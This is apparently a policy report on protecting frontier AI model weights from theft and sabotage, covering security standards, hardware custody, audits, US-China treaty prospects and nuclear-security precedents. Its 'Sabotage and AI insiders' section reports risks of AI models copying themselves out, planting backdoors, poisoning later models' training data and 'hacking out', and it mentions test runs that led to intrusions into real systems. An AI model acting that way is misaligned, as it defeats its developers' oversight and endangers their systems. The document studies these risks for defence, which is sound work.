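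That timetable may be optimistic. In May 2024 RAND identified seven urgent measures, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and hiring outsiders to test the defences, and judged that companies could complete all seven within a year. Two and a half years later, the leading developers had not fully reached SL3. Companies can evidently put off work their engineers could do, which is an argument for making the standard binding.

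The SL5 standard comes from a non-profit task force co-led by Thiergart. Its technical group includes about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft, published in March. Its 43 controls, also based on the NIST catalogue, cover only what takes years to prepare. Later versions will add the more ordinary controls, starting from the US Defense Department's rules for secret data in the cloud.

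The draft would place the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks each housed in one building. The enclaves belong to a larger network where most researchers work, which is also cut off from the internet. Buildings must follow an applicable part of the American standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They must have unbroken walls and double-door entrances, with windows only where safety codes require them, and wireless devices are banned. Racks that run the protected models need shielding against eavesdropping that cuts radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

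Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter these areas without an escort, and the company screens them again every 13 months. Two authorised people must always be present. But a company can't search government intelligence files, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a foreign service. Private companies also can't get some of the best equipment. The strongest American network encryptors, for example, are available only to the government and its contractors. A treaty requiring SL5 would therefore need governments to share people, information and equipment with developers, and some governments have little to share.

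The AI chips are another obstacle. They must keep the weights hidden even from the computer that hosts them, encrypt what they send one another, resist physical tampering and run only code with an approved digital signature. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host's processor for part of this, and their security design doesn't cover physical attacks. Manufacturers must build in these features before they finalise a chip, so a treaty signed today could not require them next year.

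### From training to customer use

The controls act on a model at every stage of its life, and some cost much more time than others.

Before training, all outside data stays in a separate staging area while software scans it for hidden attacks and people review what the software flags. This delays each new dataset. During training, every program that accesses the weights must first pass tests and receive a signature. Researchers normally run code as soon as they write it, but they can't do that inside the enclave, so small experiments take longer.

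Training across several sites is affected more. Enclaves may not connect directly to one another, and any transfer above the limit on outgoing data has to travel on encrypted drives. A courier who delivers a two-terabyte model in a day moves data at an average of 23 megabytes per second. That is fast enough for a finished model, but sites that train a model together normally exchange updates continually. Thiergart and colleagues suggest daily exchanges by courier for some kinds of training, but they call the idea speculative and accept that training across sites may be impossible under their rule.

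Once the model is finished, researchers and AI agents outside the enclave query it through a connection whose hardware limits the rate of outgoing data. The draft gives no figure for this limit. If a developer set it so that copying a two-terabyte model would take a year, the connection could carry about 63 kilobytes per second. At four bytes per token, that is nearly 16,000 tokens per second, enough for about 320 agents receiving 50 tokens per second each. If nine-tenths of the output is reasoning that the enclave can strip out, the number of agents rises to about 3,200. A thief who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size would still need three months to copy them. The limit is therefore a strong defence for internal research, but it is tight for a company that wants to run tens of thousands of agents.

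A limit on outgoing data works much less well for a popular product. A million customers receiving answers at the same rate would use 200 megabytes per second, and at that speed a thief could copy the model in under three hours. If the traffic were divided among 100 data centres, copying the model from any one of them would take about 12 days, but there would then be 100 copies to guard.

The draft avoids this problem by banning all outside connections, so customers could not use a model kept only on the SL5 network. A developer would have to sell a less sensitive model or keep another copy somewhere less secure, which a thief would target first. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose best model earns more by doing research than by serving customers. A treaty that applied their draft to every frontier model would nearly ban online sales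 of those models. It would make more sense to require SL5 for a few unreleased models and a lower level for commercial ones.

### Hardware custody

Some customers want to run a closed model in their own data centre, often because their government wants data to stay in the country. The developer then has to send the weights to a computer it doesn't control. Hardware custody means encrypting the weights so that only approved equipment can get the key.

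Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes one such system, from the company OPAQUE. When the customer's computer starts the model, it requests a single-use random challenge from a key service. Its chips sign a statement that combines the challenge with a measurement of the software they are running. The service checks that the signature is genuine, recent and still valid, and that the hardware and software meet the developer's conditions. If so, it sends a key that only this session can open. The developer can withdraw permission later, though this would not recover weights already extracted.

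The method depends on the signing key inside the chip staying secret. An attacker who extracts that key can sign false statements that the service can't tell from true ones. Researchers have carried out physical attacks of this kind on confidential computing chips, and a customer or host government with the machine in its own building has plenty of time to try. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on real Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, but its public test suite of 91 cases uses artificial certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the AI chip.

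Even genuine chips running approved software can leak the weights, because an attacker who controls the host computer might combine permitted operations to reveal them. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in having the chip enforce the order of operations, or in allowing only larger bundles of operations that have been checked for leaks. They don't yet know whether either would suit ordinary training. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth among the most important areas for further work. Hardware custody can already make theft harder for a careless or mildly dishonest host, but a treaty should not assume it will stop a state that has the machine.

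### Sabotage and AI insiders

The scale behind the SL3 standard rates only protection against theft. But many controls in the NIST catalogue, such as checking that a computer starts with genuine software, also guard against tampering, so a company that meets SL3 probably gains some protection against sabotage.

The SL5 draft goes further by aiming to keep models unaltered and available as well as secret. Under the draft, chips accept only signed code and signed firmware (the built-in software that controls the chips). Two people must approve critical operations on the weights, and the company inspects hardware for hidden changes, with X-rays if necessary. But the draft does not include the part of the NIST catalogue on backups and recovery, which matters most if an attacker destroys a model. Companies may also choose a lighter version of the building rules if they worry only about theft.

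Secret changes to a model's weights are harder to catch during training than afterwards. A developer can compute a digital fingerprint of a finished model and compare it with the file later, because any change to the file changes the fingerprint. During training the weights are supposed to change at every step, so a fingerprint can't distinguish sabotage from normal training, and the developer has to check the training code and data instead. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that existing tools can't reliably detect data poisoned by a skilled attacker, so their draft asks companies to isolate new data and pay for research into better detection.

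AI agents make both theft and sabotage harder to prevent because they already work inside the defences. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ways a model might cause serious harm, including copying itself out, hiding backdoors in code and poisoning the training data of later models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) doubts that the company would notice such behaviour in time. He points out that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and that Anthropic found the three resulting intrusions into real systems only in a later review.

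Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) replies that those runs took place in an outside company's test environment, where someone had left internet access open, and that Anthropic's internal security was not to blame. Anthropic now counts its own models "hacking out" as a risk alongside the theft of weights. It has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to weights, and it blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

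The SL5 draft has no measures specifically for a disobedient model, though some of its general measures would help. Model-designed experiments run outside the enclave with limited privileges, so their code never gets direct access to the weights. Shielded racks would block any signals a model tried to send by varying its chips' radio emissions. But measures designed for people work poorly for models. Interviews and reference checks reveal little about a model, and approval by two copies of the same model isn't independent, since both may share the same flaw. Rules for AI insiders would need to limit what an agent can do even if it passes every test of good behaviour.

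### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not confirm the report, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully" at that level (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026)). The report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

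Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claimed to be secure against states. According to Proto Thema, OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that defending against advanced state attackers would take more investment and government help. In August, it had already conceded that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers, and added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level of security.

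An incident in April 2026 supports the low rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off the company. The contractors took no weights, but SL3 is meant to stop insiders like them.

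In 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers had roughly completed SL2. If that was right, the two companies have moved up about one level since then. To reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, they would have to keep roughly that pace through two much harder levels.

Anthropic's recent work gives some idea of the staff and time required. In spring 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues and built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. He also postponed training of the next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). He promised to extend the delay if progress on safety and security fell short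 (IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*).

Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. The six-week pause is about 23 per cent of the shorter gap and 12 per cent of the longer one. If a theft would erase the whole lead, the pause would have to lower the chance of theft by at least that many percentage points to be worthwhile. This overstates the time lost to security, since Anthropic is also using the pause to make its models behave more reliably, and smaller research projects continue.

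Both companies could probably do more without new technology. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, told the Financial Times that AI companies should "be required to do a lot more". Rosen wants the government to give them classified threat assessments and specialist help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level. A binding duty at SL3 would require little more of the leading companies than they are already trying to do, but a duty at SL5 would need such a programme and a deadline years away.

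### Naming the controls or naming the attacker

A treaty can require developers to take specific measures or to withstand a specific kind of attacker. The RAND and task-force standards each describe an attacker and then list controls meant to stop it. The two kinds of rule work differently once they become law.

| Rule | How an auditor could check it | What would make it outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the weights and restrict access to authorised staff | Inspect settings and access records | Someone breaks the encryption method |
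| Limit outgoing data from the enclave | Send test data and measure the speed | Models shrink or compress better |
| Build to the intelligence-facility standard | Inspect the building | Spies find new ways to read stray signals |
| Withstand a ten-person criminal group with €1 million | Hire a similar team to attack | Old test results expire as attackers improve |
| Withstand a state's top-priority operation | No full test is practical | Old evidence expires as attackers improve |

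Controls are much easier to audit. A RAND guide contains the first rule in the table in almost those words, and two inspectors checking it would usually agree. This advantage disappears if the rule leaves its main terms undefined. The SL5 draft lets each company set its own limit on outgoing data and decide which operations need two people's approval. It also lets the company's own security chief certify the building, and Thiergart and colleagues question whether that gives meaningful assurance.

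An attacker-based rule comes closer to what governments want, but passing a test proves less than failing one. If ten independent test attacks fail, each further attempt could still have a 26 per cent chance of success, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that figure to 5 per cent would take 59 failed attacks in a row. Realistic tests also become unaffordable at the highest security levels. A government could spend €1 million on imitating a criminal group, but not $1 billion and several years on imitating a foreign intelligence service for every audit. For SL5, auditors would instead have to inspect the controls and let government hackers test parts of the system separately, for example by trying to smuggle data out of an enclave.

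There is no agreed method for such audits yet. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked audit protocols seventh among the most important areas for further work, and they ranked specifications for top-level test attacks second among the most cost-effective. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells these services, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendations.

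A list of controls usually goes out of date faster than a description of an attacker. In early December 2026 the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened existing encryption, though American officials said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. If such a discovery broke an encryption method that a treaty prescribed, a developer could comply with the treaty while leaving its weights exposed. If the treaty instead required developers to withstand a specified attacker, the developer would have to change the method without waiting for an amendment.

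Some controls age slowly, however. The SL5 draft still relies on American guidance from 1992 on stray electronic signals and a building standard from 2010. A government can also update a technical list quickly. Biometric Update's *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch, update security* reports that NIST finished revising its catalogue just before a 2 September deadline set by a presidential order that June. This took less than three months, but NIST did not need any other country's consent.

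A standard that names the attackers it covers also lets a company leave out those hardest to stop. When Anthropic introduced its third internal safety standard in May 2025, it promised to protect weights against "non-state threat actors", so it could keep that promise even if a state could steal the weights. The line between an ordinary insider and a "sophisticated" one is also a matter of judgement, and a company has an interest in drawing it in its own favour.

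A treaty would do better to specify in its main text the attacker that developers must withstand, and to list the controls in an annex that a technical body can revise. Auditors would check developers against the annex, and test attacks would show where it was out of date. If a test team reached the weights of a developer that met every listed control, the main text would still require the developer to fix the weakness at once. For SL3, governments could start with RAND's 262 controls and specify the attacker as a criminal group that a hired team can realistically imitate. For SL5, they could begin now with buildings, chip design and staff vetting, which take the longest, and add the rest as the technology arrives.

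## Whether rival states would accept the duty and could check it

A treaty would achieve little without China and the United States, which have the leading developers. Their governments also run some of the spy agencies most able to steal model weights, and each would have to accept that better security in the other country makes its own spying harder.

A treaty could impose a duty to protect, which requires a state to make its own developers guard their weights, and a separate duty not to steal, which bars its spies from taking other countries' weights. A government could accept the duty to protect and still try to steal from others. Most treaty proposals include only the duty to protect, which a government can accept without admitting that it spies.

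### Espionage under international law

No treaty bans peacetime spying in general. *Peacetime cyber espionage*, a guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, sets out the usual view that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the method a spy uses may be. This view comes from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential expert study. Theft for commercial gain has no special status, and most lawyers think it isn't prohibited by customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. Lawyers disagree about whether the TRIPS agreement protects trade secrets against a foreign state. In 2020 the Pentagon's chief lawyer argued that customary law cannot forbid espionage, because many states practise it and no treaty bans it.

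In *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, Terry (2024) disagrees. He starts from the rule that no state may exercise its power on another's territory without permission. A foreign aircraft that crosses a border uninvited breaks this rule even if it does no damage, and he thinks a hacker who copies files from a server in another country breaks it too. In February 2024 the African Union took the same position on behalf of its 55 member states.

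The two views differ less over sabotage than over copying. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts accept that hacking can violate sovereignty if it has harmful effects in the target state, so secretly corrupting a model on a foreign server could be unlawful on either view, while copying the model would be unlawful only on Terry's view. Britain rejects both views because it doesn't regard sovereignty as a binding rule in its own right.

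China's official position appears closer to Terry's. China lists unauthorised penetration of another state's networks among the acts that may violate sovereignty, though the wording doesn't make clear whether the intruder must also cause disruption or damage (CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)* reproduces the text). China also holds that no state should knowingly let others use its territory for hacking that undermines national security. A treaty could build on that by requiring each party to stop criminals on its territory from attacking foreign developers. For a government that tolerates such groups, this duty would be more demanding than the cybercrime conventions but less demanding than a promise to give up spying.

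A duty not to steal weights would therefore create new law, at least in the view of the United States. The nearest precedent is a political promise from 2015.

### Whether the 2015 pledge held

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets or other intellectual property in order to give companies a competitive advantage. The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) also announced a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue and a hotline. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) says more broadly that states should not support such misappropriation, whether or not it involves hacking. Applied to model weights, that wording would also cover bribing an engineer to hand them over.

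The promise followed two years of American pressure. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and shortly before Xi's visit the press reported that the US was preparing sanctions. China then sent a delegation to Washington for four days of talks, according to Morrison's memorandum for the US Senate, *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property* (2019).

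The pledge did not cover spying for national security, and neither president said where the line between commerce and security lay. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, suggests that Chinese leaders may have seen the theft of technology with both civilian and military uses as a security matter, and so outside the pledge. Frontier weights are an extreme case of such technology, because the same stolen file could be used to write software for a company and to plan cyberattacks for an army.

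Chinese hacking of Western companies did fall. The security company FireEye studied 262 successful intrusions by 72 groups it linked to China. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* summarises FireEye's count as a drop from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and attributes it to Chinese military reform, public exposure and American pressure. Thirteen groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Some of the effort may also have moved to Russia. Segal cites a report by Kaspersky, a Russian security company, that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

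American officials disagreed about what happened next. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative found that China still supported theft from American companies' networks. That August a senior intelligence official said Chinese cyber activity continued, but at volumes "significantly lower" than before the 2015 commitments. Morrison reports both statements and adds that the government had published no statistics that could settle the matter. Mitchell (2018), in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*, found that the trade office had cited only one case from after 2015, the indictment of a Chinese technology company. Christopher Painter, formerly the State Department's top cyber official, told Mitchell that the trade office's report did not clearly show that the Chinese state had breached the agreement. The Washington Times (2018) reported that by November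 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency was saying that China was well beyond the agreement's bounds.

Both sides of that argument could be right, because the spies had changed their methods. Much of the work passed from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more skilled and chose their targets more carefully. CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, concluded that damage to American interests was a better measure than the number of attacks. In 2018, CNAS, a Washington think tank, found little evidence of blatant breaches but thought the vague terms made any breach hard to prove.

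Past experience gives some support to a pledge not to steal weights. After the United States and China agreed in September 2015 not to hack companies for commercial gain, Britain obtained a similar pledge from China within a month, and the G20 adopted almost the same wording that November. Fewer break-ins help companies whose secrets are spread across thousands of files. They help an AI developer much less, because a thief needs to succeed only once to take a whole model. A pledge that led to fewer but more skilled break-ins would therefore be of little value to developers.

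The 2015 U.S.–China agreement also lacked any means of enforcement or of checking compliance, as *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.–China Cybersecurity Agreement* (Mussington, 2015) points out. The dialogue that might have filled this gap met three times by the end of 2016 and again in October 2017, but the trade dispute may then have ended it.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists think rival states should be able to damage one another's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a balance they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They assume that if only one state had superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work), it could dominate the rest. A government that saw a rival getting close would therefore try to stop it. It could secretly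 corrupt the rival's training runs, then hack its data centres or power supply, and finally bomb them. If every government expects this, none gains by racing ahead.

On this argument, states have a reason to want their rivals' weights to stay vulnerable. Spying reveals a rival's progress, and the same access can let an attacker corrupt the model. A laboratory at SL5 would block both spying and sabotage. A rival state might see the new walls and shielded racks as preparation for a rush to superintelligence, and attack before construction was finished.

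But governments can't leave a weakness open only to each other. A flaw that lets Chinese intelligence into an American laboratory may also let in a criminal group, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Their strategy fits a standard designed to stop criminals much better than one designed to stop major powers.

The threat of sabotage may also be too uncertain to deter anyone. A government that launches nuclear missiles can be confident of terrible damage, but a saboteur has to guess how advanced the rival's project is, whether it kept a clean backup, and whether a second site is training the same model. A failed attack delays the rival by a few weeks and shows it which security gap to close.

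Rival states could still sabotage a project whose weights were secure, because encryption does not protect power lines or cooling plants. But if better security removes the quiet forms of sabotage, a frightened government has only the violent ones left, and a missile strike on a data centre could start a war.

A treaty could reduce the fear by supplying some of what governments now learn from spies. For example, inspectors might confirm that a newly fortified site was not conducting a training run above an agreed size. This would require far more access than a duty to protect weights alone. Without such information, an SL5 duty could worsen a rivalry, whereas an SL3 duty would leave the strongest states much of their current ability to spy.

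China's public position is hard to reconcile with deterrence by sabotage. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) opposes cyber sabotage of any country's critical infrastructure, including its defence technology and industry. But the paper does not name AI data centres, and a government that feared permanent domination might ignore it.

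### When a state gains from a treaty

A government weighing a duty to protect would compare the thefts it prevents with what it gives up. Let p0 be the yearly chance that a third party, such as a criminal group, steals the rival's weights without a treaty, and p1 the chance with one. H is the harm such a theft would do to this state. E is the yearly value of the spying it gives up, and C is its own yearly cost of complying. The state gains if

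(p0 − p1) × H > E + C.

Suppose the treaty cuts the chance from 10 to 4 per cent, E is 5 and C is 3. If H is 100, the treaty prevents an expected harm of 6 and costs 8, so the state refuses. If H is 200, it prevents 12 and the state accepts. The state breaks even when H is about 133. These numbers, like those in the table, are illustrative, and the units could be billions of dollars.

The state's loss, E, is above zero even if it never promises to stop spying, because a rival that guards its weights better is harder to steal from. The size of the loss depends on how strict the standard is.

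| Standard | Fall in the yearly chance of third-party theft | E | C | H must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops criminals (about SL3) | 5 points | 1 | 2 | 60 |
| The example above | 6 points | 5 | 3 | 133 |
| Also stops most state spies (about SL5) | 8 points | 12 | 10 | 275 |

On these assumptions, a rival accepts the weakest standard most readily, because it stops most criminals while leaving the rival's own spies a fair chance of success. The rival's ranking of the standards would change only if the stricter standard prevented far more thefts by third parties, such as other states.

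A government that relies on sabotage as a deterrent would add the value of that option to the right-hand side. If it put that value at 5, the right-hand side in the example would rise from 8 to 13, and the government would refuse even at H = 200.

The inequality also shows that China and the United States may gain little at present. For the United States, p0 − p1 is close to zero because Chinese developers publish most of their best models. China has more to fear from a stolen American model, but p0 should count only the risk that would remain without a treaty, and the leading American companies are already working towards SL3. E is also large for China because it is short of chips.

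Washington would probably also want China to promise not to steal. If that promise would save the United States S a year when kept, and k is the chance that China keeps it, the expected gain is k × S. Suppose the duty to protect brings Washington nothing, E is 1 because there is little Chinese work to steal, C is 3 and S is 20. Washington then accepts only if it puts k above 20 per cent, because k × S must exceed E + C. The history of the 2015 pledge could support an estimate above or below that.

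### Checking without exposing the defences

A duty to protect model weights is in one respect easier to check than a ban on weapons. A government gains by hiding forbidden missiles, but if it lets its developers neglect security, it endangers its own companies first. Inspectors would therefore mostly look for carelessness and cost-cutting. If the treaty also limited AI development, they would have to look for secret copies of the weights as well.

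The difficulty is that a thorough inspection report would make an excellent guide for a burglar. Each method of checking exposes something different.

Peer review is the mildest way to check compliance. A state invites experts from other countries to compare its laws, its regulator and perhaps one or two sites with the agreed standard, and it keeps their report confidential. The nuclear field has long used reviews like this. They help a willing government find its weak points, but a government that chooses its own reviewers will tend to choose friendly ones. A rival would learn more if it could nominate an expert from a third country and read at least a summary of the findings.

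Auditors from firms approved by both governments could inspect the site more closely. The rival would receive only a certificate and a list of the controls that failed and have since been repaired. Sampling would limit how much even the auditors saw. Suppose a developer must meet the 262 controls in RAND's SL3 standard, and the auditors inspect 20 of them, chosen by a random draw that both governments trust. If the developer fails 26 of the 262, the auditors have about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, although they examine less than 8 per cent of the controls. If it fails only two, the chance drops to 15 per cent. Sampling would therefore usually detect general neglect but would probably miss a single gap, which is all a skilled thief needs.

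Rival states could test the defences jointly. The developer would place a decoy file, as large as the real weights but filled with random numbers, behind the same defences. A team of hackers from both sides would try to steal it and prove success by producing the file's digital fingerprint. This would put no real weights at risk, but the visiting hackers would learn how the defences are laid out. To prevent that, the team could attack a replica at a neutral site, and auditors could confirm that the real site follows the same design. Neither side would use its best zero-days in such an exercise, so a failed attack would be weak evidence of what either side's intelligence service could do.

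Hardware could provide assurance between inspectors' visits. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor attached to an AI chip inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. They also consider limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips, so that the chips can be used to answer questions in text but not as part of a large training run elsewhere. An inspector would need to see the cables and devices but none of the developer's code. Limiting the data flow would also slow anyone trying to copy the weights, so the same equipment could help enforce both a security duty and a limit on training.

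Each government would suspect the other of building a back door into the equipment. A partial remedy is to order more devices than the site needs and let the rival choose some at random to take apart. This is more likely to catch a flaw in the whole batch than one altered device.

Two governments could also use confidential computing to run an agreed program that checks a developer's settings and access records and returns only "pass" or "fail". Neither would see the other's data, as long as the chips resisted tampering. Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the methods they reviewed need years of development. They think more access, such as physical inspection, can often replace missing technology. That trade is awkward for weight security, because the defender wants to limit access.

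They also expect staff interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well. An engineer knows whether colleagues skip the two-person rule and can say so without handing over a network diagram. This works only where the engineer can speak safely. At a site protected as a state secret, a government might prosecute the engineer for espionage for saying the same thing.

None of these methods can check a duty not to steal. No intelligence agency will open its files to a rival, so the victim has to discover the theft and identify the thief. According to FireEye, investigators identify attackers by combining clues such as working hours, language settings and reused tools, some of which an attacker can fake, and they never find a "smoking gun". A spy agency that ran a stolen model only on its own computers might leave no further trace. Negotiators could still include the promise, as the two presidents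 did in 2015, but they should not count on it for security.

### The US-China talks of 2026

The two governments began talking about AI in 2026, though not about protecting weights. After Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, both sides signalled interest in "guardrails" and agreed to set up a government dialogue, as Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper recount in The Wire China.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, held the first talks in New York in September. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Later that week, at a summit in Washington, the two presidents established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The Korea Times'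 *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as promising another exchange by November. The announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency gave a more general account, in which Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the military understanding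 would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Bessent also said that the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

Nothing published from these meetings appears to mention weight theft, a common security standard or inspections. Trump's remarks make inspections look unlikely for now. He told reporters in September that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). China wants global standards for testing large models. In July it launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

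Some people outside government suggest starting with easier matters. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that countries should first agree on small things, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify one another's promises. Loke and Casper would begin with open-weight models, because researchers anywhere can download and test them without trusting a foreign government. That would give officials practice working together, but it avoids the hardest part of a weights treaty, which is letting a rival near something secret.

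The incident channel is the most useful result so far for weight security. If an unknown group stole a frontier model, the victim's government could use the channel to warn the other government before the group attacked anyone. It would be much slower to give that warning if it suspected the other government of the theft.

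## How nuclear security rules were formed and revised

The rules for guarding plutonium and enriched uranium are the closest precedent for a duty to protect model weights. They began as expert advice that no state had to follow, but suppliers and national governments soon made it binding in many countries. The nuclear material convention changed much more slowly. A meeting of experts found in May 2001 that it needed strengthening, but the stronger version did not take effect until May 2016.

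### How advice became binding

Bufford's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and the 2005 Amendment* traces the first international advice on protecting nuclear material to a series of airline hijackings and other terrorist attacks, which led people in the nuclear field to worry that terrorists might steal material and use it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) convened a panel of experts, who published recommendations in 1972. Another group revised them, and the agency issued the result in 1975 as INFCIRC/225.

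The advice sets stricter measures for material that would be more useful in a bomb. Category I covers at least two kilograms of plutonium or five of highly enriched uranium, which operators should keep in an inner area that only vetted people and their escorted visitors may enter. Smaller amounts fall into Categories II and III, which need fewer barriers and checks.

The 1989 edition of the IAEA's *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (INFCIRC/225) describes its recommendations as "not mandatory upon a State" and disclaims any responsibility for supervising them. Uranium suppliers often require them anyway. *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* (Everton, Bayer and Carlson, 2010) explains that all of Australia's uranium supply agreements require both parties to apply INFCIRC/225 to the material. American and Canadian agreements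 have similar terms. Some agreements also let the supplier check how the material is protected. Under an arrangement with India, for example, American officials can visit certain reprocessing plants, view the perimeter, entrances and central alarm station, and help write a confidential report.

Groups of countries also adopted the advice. In 1977 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear material and technology, recommended it to those members' customers as "a useful basis" for their own systems. *Establishing International Standards for Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (Jenkins, 1998) lists two agreements that made it the minimum standard: a treaty among African states and a US-Russian agreement on uranium from weapons. Turkey based a 1979 regulation on the 1977 edition, and the Czech Republic issued similar rules in 1997. Russia, Britain, France and the United States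 set rules that went further than the advice.

Security conditions on nuclear exports worked only on countries that needed to buy them. Jenkins noted in 1998 that outsiders knew little about security standards in China, India, Pakistan and Israel, which could all produce their own nuclear material. Security conditions attached to AI chips likewise work only on countries that need to buy the chips.

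### Why the first treaty covered so little

IAEA members also wanted binding rules for nuclear material that crossed borders. When they negotiated the convention in the late 1970s, the United States proposed that it cover material in domestic use as well. Other governments refused because they considered protecting their own sites a national matter. The United States objected to standards for military material. The negotiators agreed that international transport was the most urgent problem and left domestic material for later.

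The convention they adopted in 1979 therefore required states to guard civilian material only while it was travelling between countries or in temporary storage on the way. Its criminal offences applied more widely. In *Raising International Standards for Protecting Nuclear Materials from Theft and Sabotage* (2000), Bunn, a former American arms-control negotiator, points out that the duty to guard applied to only a small share of the material that could be used in weapons, and usually only briefly.

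The convention needed 21 ratifications to enter into force and did not get them until 1987, probably in part because each party had to write new crimes and extradition rules into its own law. Article 14 required parties to send the IAEA the laws they had passed to carry out the convention, but by 1998 most of the 60 parties had not done so. Other governments therefore had no assurance that these parties were complying.

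### From the 1992 review to the 2005 amendment

Thirty-five parties attended the first review conference in 1992 and agreed unanimously that the convention needed no changes. Bufford suggests that work on updating INFCIRC/225 may have reduced the pressure to change the treaty. At the time, governments were also more worried about states acquiring nuclear weapons than about terrorists stealing nuclear material.

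Thefts in the former Soviet Union soon made that conclusion look complacent. In 1993, two men entered a Russian store of submarine fuel through an unprotected gate and a hole in a fence, sawed off a padlock and took 4.5 kilograms of enriched uranium. Two years later, Russia's nuclear regulator reviewed the known thefts at sites it supervised. Insiders had taken part in every one, and the sites' security and accounting systems had detected none.

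In 1998 the United States circulated a draft amendment that would have covered civilian material in domestic use, required protection comparable to INFCIRC/225, and made each party report on its measures at least every five years. A later edition of INFCIRC/225 would have bound a party only once that party had accepted it.

Belgium, France, Germany, Sweden and Britain, all of which had large stocks of civilian plutonium, objected even to this. In late 1999 they called it "inopportune" to consider a revision and asked for studies first. The United States then made two large concessions. It would ask parties only to give "due consideration" to INFCIRC/225, and it dropped the proposed regular reports.

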